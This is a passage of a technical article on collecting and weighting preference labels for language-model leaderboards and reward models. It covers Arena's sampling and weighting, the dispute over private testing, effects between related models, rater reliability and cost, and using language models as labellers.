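Suppose the rule shows a pair in 10% of rounds and the first model wins 60% of the votes. After 1,000 rounds, the pair has about 100 votes and 60 wins. Each win counts 1/0.1 = 10 times, which makes 600, and dividing by the 1,000 rounds gives 60%. The correction still works if the probability changes from round to round. The expected contribution of any round is

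probability of showing the pair × win rate × 1/probability = win rate.

If the probability is zero, the contribution is always zero and no weight can correct it. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because they give a few votes very large weights. Even in this mild example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for a simple average of 100 votes.

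Nie and colleagues found that weighting removed the bias but made the squared error 2.4 to 4 times as large. In their test with five options, the algorithm chose at random 10% of the time, so any option other than the current favourite had a 2% chance of being chosen, and each of its ratings counted 50 times.

Chiang and colleagues require every pair's probability of being sampled to stay above some fixed positive level for their confidence intervals to be valid. Their sampling formula doesn't guarantee this. If a pair's first few votes all go the same way, its estimated variance can be zero, which makes its sampling probability zero too. A developer could reserve a tenth of the votes for pairs drawn uniformly at random. No vote would then count more than ten times as much as it would under uniform sampling.

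The platform also gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score, fitted to all the votes. If the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold, an unweighted fit approaches the right scores as votes accumulate, whichever pairs the rule favours, and weighting mostly adds noise. If they don't hold, the fitted scores depend on which pairs meet most often. Weighting each vote's penalty by the inverse of the probability that the rule chose that pair gives the scores expected if every pair had met equally often.

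### How many votes the rule saved

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and simulating new votes from those scores. Estimating the pairwise win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the adaptive rule, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed with random sampling. Estimating the overall scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the adaptive rule, just under 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed with random sampling.

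The saving on scores is probably small because every vote on a model helps determine its score, whoever the opponent is, so having few votes on one pair does little harm. The formula also measures uncertainty about win rates, not scores. Leaderboards rank models by score, so the 5% figure is the relevant one for them. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but real votes may not.

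### The platform's current policy

The platform, now called Arena, no longer describes its sampling in terms of the 2024 formula. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, public models have a "typically uniform" chance of appearing, but Arena samples new and leading models more often. An earlier version, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, gave new models a weight of 5 until they reached 3,000 votes and 1 afterwards, and gave the ten highest-scoring models a weight of 3. Extra votes for new models reduce uncertainty where it is greatest, but Arena samples leading models more often to give visitors better answers.

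According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company introduced an improved scheme in July 2025 that weights votes in inverse proportion to how often they appear in the data. The change widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in the ranking.

Arena's claim that the weighting keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities is too strong. A retired model has no chance of meeting a new one, and weighting by how often models meet doesn't correct for changes in the prompts or in the way people vote.

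In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit before counting the votes in May.

### The dispute over private testing

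*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the platform using records of two million comparisons and 243 public models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

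They also found that the platform sampled models very unequally. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest rate for the startup Reka was 3.3%. The platform officially listed only 47 models as retired, but it had almost stopped showing 205 without announcing it.

Publishing the best of several scores produces the same error as reporting only the winning caption. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

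In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected several of the claims. It pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that every company could use it. It said it deliberately showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them. It also estimated the benefit of private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as fresh votes arrived.

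Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a much larger benefit, but their paper gives two different figures for it, about 100 points with ten versions and about 50 points with 20. The size of the benefit depends on how much the versions differ, which the simulation had to assume. On the platform's scale, a version with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of decisive votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

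LMArena's estimate is plausible for versions that are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the highest-scoring one raises the score further, but part of that increase reflects a real preference among Arena's voters.

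It is less clear whether the improvement extends to other uses. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from the platform, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

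Weighting can correct for unequal sampling, but not for private testing, because the unsuccessful versions never enter the public ranking. Collecting fresh votes works better. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 2,000 unbiased votes reduce the error to 6.6 points if the old votes stay in the average. Using only the fresh votes removes the error. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive.

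Retiring models is harder to correct for. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, the second of which gradually became more common. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but 20% on the second. When they retired D halfway through, most of its recorded results came from the first kind, and this changed the ranking of the other models too.

They recommend publishing every test result, limiting the number of private versions and returning to the 2024 sampling rule. That rule would direct votes towards uncertain pairs instead of famous models. Judging by Chiang and colleagues' simulation, though, it would make the overall scores only slightly more precise.

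### Near-copies and close matches

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one score per model can predict all the pairwise results, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models collected between April 2023 and August 2024. Votes between related models were more one-sided than the scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

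The researchers measured the effect with a multiplier k on the score gap:

P(A beats B) = σ(k × (s(A) − s(B))).

For unrelated models, k is 1. For related models, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave k values of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 for the same three groups, with wider margins of error.

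A likely explanation is that versions of the same model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. The effect also depends on how one treats ties, which were more common between such versions (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). When Bakshi and colleagues included all ties in the fit, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21.

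Correcting for the effect hardly changed the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The effect could matter more under a rule that strongly favoured close matches, because related models often have similar scores and would be paired more often.

In the Llama 3 case, the two models' results against others imply a score gap of 0.42 in logistic units, while their direct votes imply 0.61. If half the information about the gap came from direct votes, the fitted gap would be about 0.51. That would predict a 62.5% win rate between the two models, below the roughly 65% implied by their direct votes, and would overstate the difference in their results against other models. Inverse-probability weighting would limit this overstatement by reducing the influence of the extra direct votes.

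The extra votes are still useful for finding out which of two related models people prefer. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points. With votes against other opponents, an error of 2.5 points remained no matter how many votes were collected. A company deciding whether to replace an old version should therefore collect direct votes and use the win rate rather than the difference in scores.

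Reward models use the same formula, and many preference datasets include both pairs of responses from the same model and pairs from different models. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that reward model scores might also misstate the odds. In human comparisons of summaries, pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone, so it is still unclear whether reward models have this problem.

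### Using the labels for another model

Labels usually remain in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested whether data chosen for one model also helps another. They used a support vector machine and two neural networks to classify four collections of short texts, such as film reviews and questions. Each model selected training examples, and they then trained all three models on each selection.

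Classifiers trained on examples they had selected themselves beat random selection in 60.9% of the results, but those trained on another classifier's selection did so in only 37.5%. On customer reviews, one network reached 74.1% accuracy with random examples, 74.8% with its own selection and 71.5% with the other network's.

Reuse worked better for finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. On one large collection, an older statistical model scored 73.8 when trained on random examples, 75.5 on examples it selected itself and 75.4 on examples selected by a neural network. The benefit therefore depends on the task as well as the pair of models. These classifiers are much smaller than current language models, which often start from similar pretraining and may find the same examples useful.

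*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides newer evidence, from preference data, on whether pairs chosen with one model help train another. A Skywork reward model supplied the features for choosing pairs, and a different model, Tülu 3, was trained on those pairs. With DPO, pairs chosen for a large difference in quality gave better results than random pairs, but pairs chosen for uncertainty did not. A large difference in quality probably holds for any model trained on the pair, whereas one model's uncertainty may not matter to another.

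Weighting could make selected labels more suitable for reuse, but only if the developer knows how likely each pair was to be chosen. Many selection rules, including APO and infomax, always choose the pairs with the highest scores, so every other pair has zero probability of being chosen and no weights can recover the original mix. A developer who expects to reuse the data can instead draw pairs at random, with higher probabilities for the more useful ones, and store each probability with its label.

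It also helps to collect labels on some pairs chosen at random. Lowell and colleagues point out that without such a sample, a developer can't tell whether active selection helped, and that success early in a project doesn't guarantee success later. With 1,000 of these labels set aside for testing, the margin of error on a reward model's accuracy is about plus or minus three percentage points. The same labels can test any later model, since no earlier model influenced which pairs they cover.

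## Which rater should be asked, and when is a model's label enough?

Most of the methods so far choose which comparison to label but leave the choice of rater to chance. But a developer may be able to buy labels from crowd workers, experts and language models, which differ widely in price and accuracy. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a selection rule for subjective tasks should also decide which person or model to ask.

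### Reliability and price

The usual approach gives each rater a reliability, r, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(the rater prefers A) = σ(r × (s(A) − s(B))).

Papers often call a rater's reliability, r, the rater's rationality. A rater with a reliability of 0 answers at random, and one with a very high reliability almost always picks the response with the higher score. In this model, all raters share the same scores and differ only in how closely they follow them.

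One label then provides r²p(1 − p) units of information about the score gap, where r is the rater's reliability and p is the chance that the rater picks A. A higher r increases r² but also pushes p towards 0 or 1, which shrinks p(1 − p). Suppose a crowd worker has a reliability of 0.5 and charges 20 cents a label, while an expert has a reliability of 2 and charges $1.50. These prices are roughly a minute's pay at $12 and $90 an hour.

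| Score gap | Worker picks the better response | Expert picks the better response | Information per dollar, worker | Information per dollar, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 60% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 73% | 98% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 88% | 99.97% | 0.13 | 0.001 |

For the same money, the expert provides twice as much information on the close pair, but the worker provides five times as much when the gap is 2. At a gap of 4, the worker's label provides about 20 times as much information as the expert's, even before accounting for price. The expert's answer confirms which response is better but not by how much. The worker sometimes picks the worse response, but less often when the gap is larger, so a set of the worker's answers shows how large the gap is. For any given gap, the most informative rater picks the better response about 92% of the time.

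The size of the gap matters because a reward model must weight features relative to one another. If a developer only wants to know which of two responses is better, a label from the more reliable rater is always at least as useful as one from the less reliable rater.

### Choosing the conversation and the rater together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add reliability to D-optimal design, which chooses the labels that most reduce overall uncertainty about the reward model's weights. Each rater has a separate reliability for each topic, since a lawyer may judge legal answers well and poems badly. The algorithm works as follows:

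1. For every combination of conversation and rater, calculate how much a label would increase the determinant of the information matrix, using the current weights.
2. Choose the combination with the largest increase.
3. Ask that rater to compare the two responses.
4. Refit the weights, multiplying each score gap by the reliability of the rater who judged it, and repeat.

The rule counts labels, not dollars, so a developer whose raters charge different prices would have to add the price.

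Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable rater is not always the most informative, and conclude that developers should not ask only lawyers about legal answers. Their argument for using a variety of raters is narrow, because their model gives lawyers and everyone else the same preferences about legal answers.

In a simulation with 20 raters, five topics and five weights, each method selected 1,000 labels from 10,000 candidate comparisons. The average distance between the estimated and true weights was 3.30 with random selection, 2.16 when the algorithm chose only the raters, 1.48 when it chose only the conversations, and 1.25 when it chose both. Choosing conversations helped more than choosing raters. However, the true weights are only 1.12 from zero, so setting every weight to zero would have given a smaller error than any of these methods.

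A second experiment used PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for responses from many language models. The researchers sorted the raters into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, then selected 5,000 labels to train a linear reward model. They used the model to pick the best of two to four responses to each prompt and averaged the scores people had given its picks. With batches of 50 labels, the average was 69.7 when the algorithm chose both raters and conversations, 69.3 when it chose only raters, 68.4 when it chose only conversations, and 68.7 with random selection. With batches of 100, the advantage of choosing both over random selection fell from 1.0 point to 0.5. PRISM has only one user's answer for each comparison, so the data can't show how another group would have judged the same pair.

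Learning the reliabilities also takes labels. Liu and colleagues estimated them from existing preferences before selecting the 5,000 labels. A developer without such data would have to measure 308 combinations of group and topic. Even 50 answers for each would take 15,400 labels, three times the experiment's budget. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, overestimating the reliabilities made little difference, but the simulation did not include underestimates. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026) instead learn the scores and the workers' reliability jointly from the same comparisons in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*.

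### Deciding when to ask, and whom

Dual active learning uses a fixed number of labels. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the system decide whether to ask a question. It models the problem as a bandit whose arms produce items of unknown value. At each step the system either pulls an arm and collects the item's value without seeing it, or pays a rater to compare two items. The raters share the same values but differ in reliability and price.

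In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student. The conferences are the arms, the types of paper are the items, and three professors are the raters. The algorithm, called active teacher selection (ATS), repeats these steps:

1. Maintain a probability distribution over the items' values and over how often each arm produces each item.
2. Simulate what might follow each possible pull or question. To value the later steps, assume that the system always pulls the arm that looks best.
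3. Take the action with the highest expected total value after subtracting raters' fees, with later rewards counting for less.
4. Update the distribution with the result.

An earlier method, described in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), considered only how much the next answer would improve the estimates.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the conference problem 25 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. ATS earned more reward than schedules that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then kept recommending whichever conference looked best. A version of ATS that chose when to ask but was given a professor at random typically failed to identify the best conference.

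The choice of professor matters so much because the three professors' reliabilities are 0, 0.01 and 50. In the paper's example, the most relevant type of paper has a value of 8 and the least relevant has 1. The first professor would choose correctly between them 50% of the time, the second 51.7% of the time, and the third almost always. The fixed schedules relied on the second professor, so they are a weak baseline.

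The paper suggests that the second professor can be more informative than the third, because a noisy rater's mistakes reveal the size of a difference. That is true in principle, but measuring a difference of 3 with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers from the second professor, compared with about 20 from a professor with a reliability of 0.8.

In another simulation, the arms were COVID-19 vaccines and the "raters" were tests, ranging from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. ATS identified the best vaccine with few tests. Choosing vaccines at random without testing earned slightly more because it avoided the cost of testing, but it did not identify the best vaccine. Both problems have only three kinds of item, few enough for exact probability calculations. A neural reward model would need an approximation such as an ensemble.

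### Letting a model label some of the pairs

A developer can treat a language model as another, very cheap rater. According to *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), if the model flips a random share ε of the labels that people would have given, each of its labels carries at most (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a person's. That limit is 0.36 when 20% are flipped and 0.04 when 40% are. On a pair that people split 95 to 5, a label from a model that flips 20% carries about 0.10 as much information as a person's.

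If a model's label costs a tenth of a cent and carries only 4% as much information as a $1 human label, it still provides 40 times as much information per dollar. Random errors alone are therefore rarely a reason to pay people. Systematic errors are a better reason, because buying more labels doesn't average them out. If a language model always picks the longer of two answers to a tax question, a reward model trained on a million of its labels will do the same.

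*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to look for a language model's labeling mistakes. The language model labels every pair, and the reward model trains on those labels. RLTHF keeps the labels that the reward model's score gap strongly supports and, without human review, reverses those it strongly contradicts. People label the pairs that fall just short of the threshold for reversal, and the reward model trains again on the corrected data. On Anthropic's dialogue data and the TL;DR summaries, the paper reports matching full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort.

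A consistent bias could escape this check, because the reward model would learn it too and then support the biased labels. As a safeguard, RLTHF has people review a sample of the best-supported labels. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, so it would reveal only a serious mismatch.

Other methods set a standard for the model's agreement with people. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes Cascaded Selective Evaluation, which uses a model judge's confidence to decide which comparisons to escalate and is designed to guarantee a chosen level of agreement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether replacing human annotators with a model is justified.

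### CoAct's consistency check

CoAct trains a language model on reasoning problems, using the model's own labels where its answers agree. Each of its four rounds has five steps:

1. The model writes eight responses to each question.
2. CoAct pairs a response that gives the most common final answer with one that gives the least common, and labels the first as better.
3. The label passes the consistency check if at least four of the eight responses gave the most common answer (five for physics questions).
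4. An oracle checks 300 pairs. Half are those with the least agreement. The other half passed the check, but their questions are the least similar to ones on which the oracle has already confirmed the model's label.
5. The model writes new questions like those it labelled correctly and labels them in the same way. It then trains on the oracle's labels and on its own labels that passed the check, using a variant of DPO.

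The oracle was GPT-5 with the correct answers supplied, and GPT-5 without the answers worked about as well. The paper concludes that powerful language models can replace people as the oracle, but it did not test any human raters.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved after four rounds, or 1,200 oracle labels. The alternatives are three rules based on uncertainty.

| Model | Test | Before | Random | Best alternative | CoAct |
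|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Grade-school maths | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Competition maths | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Grade-school maths | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Competition maths | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

CoAct gained an average of 13.3 points on grade-school maths, 8.2 on competition maths and 13.2 on physics across the two models. The paper reports that CoAct leads the strongest baseline by 4 to 8 points, but the table shows leads of 0.3 to 4.8.

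Most of this lead seems to come from the model's own labels rather than from better questions to the oracle. CoAct's Llama model scored 36.4% on grade-school maths with the oracle's labels alone, which was below the best alternative. Adding the model's own labels and new questions raised the score to 43.6%.

The consistency check can also be badly wrong. In the last round with Llama, the oracle rejected 83–87% of the labels that had passed the check on unfamiliar questions. The check relies on counting final answers, so it can't be used to judge which of two condolence letters is better.

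### When disagreement is not error

The reliability models assume a single correct set of scores, though people may reasonably disagree about something like a condolence letter. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) makes this assumption even for controversial and subjective topics, estimating each rater's reliability together with one hidden "true preference". The main objection is that a rater who disagrees with the majority may be accurately reporting a different preference.

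Suppose 80% of raters prefer brief answers, 20% prefer detailed ones, and each rater picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. Brief answers win 74% of comparisons. If a system fits one score to everyone and doesn't allow negative reliabilities, it will give the minority a reliability of zero, as if they were clicking at random. Their labels appear to carry no information, so the system stops asking them. Among the remaining raters, brief answers win 90% of the time, and the estimated score gap rises from 1.05 to 2.20.

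Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that raters' estimated reliability could correlate with education or cultural background, and that a system might then ask some groups too rarely. They suggest fairness constraints on who gets the questions and audits of the reliability estimates.

An alternative is to judge raters by their self-consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring whether a rater's answers stay the same over time and when the wording or order changes. Raters with consistent minority views would keep their influence, but so would those who always pick the longer response. Repeating questions also uses up labels. With 20 repeats per rater, a consistency of 68% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the estimate would identify only very erratic raters.

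Modelling groups separately avoids treating disagreement as error, but can be expensive. If one reward model needs 5,000 labels, 14 separate ones need 70,000. *ACTOR* (2023) shares most of the network across raters but gives each one a separate head, then chooses both the rater and the text to label. It reports lower annotation costs while modelling individual views. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts for how each rater uses a 0–100 scale and pulls these adjustments towards the average. This adds only a few numbers per rater, but it can't represent a group that gives more weight to detail and less to warmth.

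A developer can also select raters for variety. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulations on recorded labels for 990 chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by about 73 people. Choosing the rater whose earlier conversations were least like the new one used 38% fewer labels than training on every label, and predicted the majority's judgement better. But choosing raters at random used 37% fewer, so nearly all of the reduction came from not asking everyone.

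A rule that favoured the most unusual raters made predictions fairer but less accurate overall. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, it reduced the mismatch for the worst-served tenth of raters from 0.48 to 0.37, but raised the overall mismatch from 0.11 to 0.14. In two other datasets with only three or four labels per text, choosing raters deliberately made little difference to the number of labels needed.

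A simpler method is to set a quota of labels for each group. Estimating a group's preference between two kinds of response to within five percentage points takes about 385 labels from that group. If the group makes up 10% of raters, random selection would need about 3,850 labels to include that many, while a quota could collect 385 from the group and 385 from everyone else. However, when half the labels come from a tenth of the population and the developer weights them to match the population, estimating the overall average takes 64% more labels than random selection would for the same precision.

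Whether developers use quotas or separate models, they still have to decide how much each group's preferences should count when one chatbot serves everyone. Freedman and colleagues describe this as an open problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.
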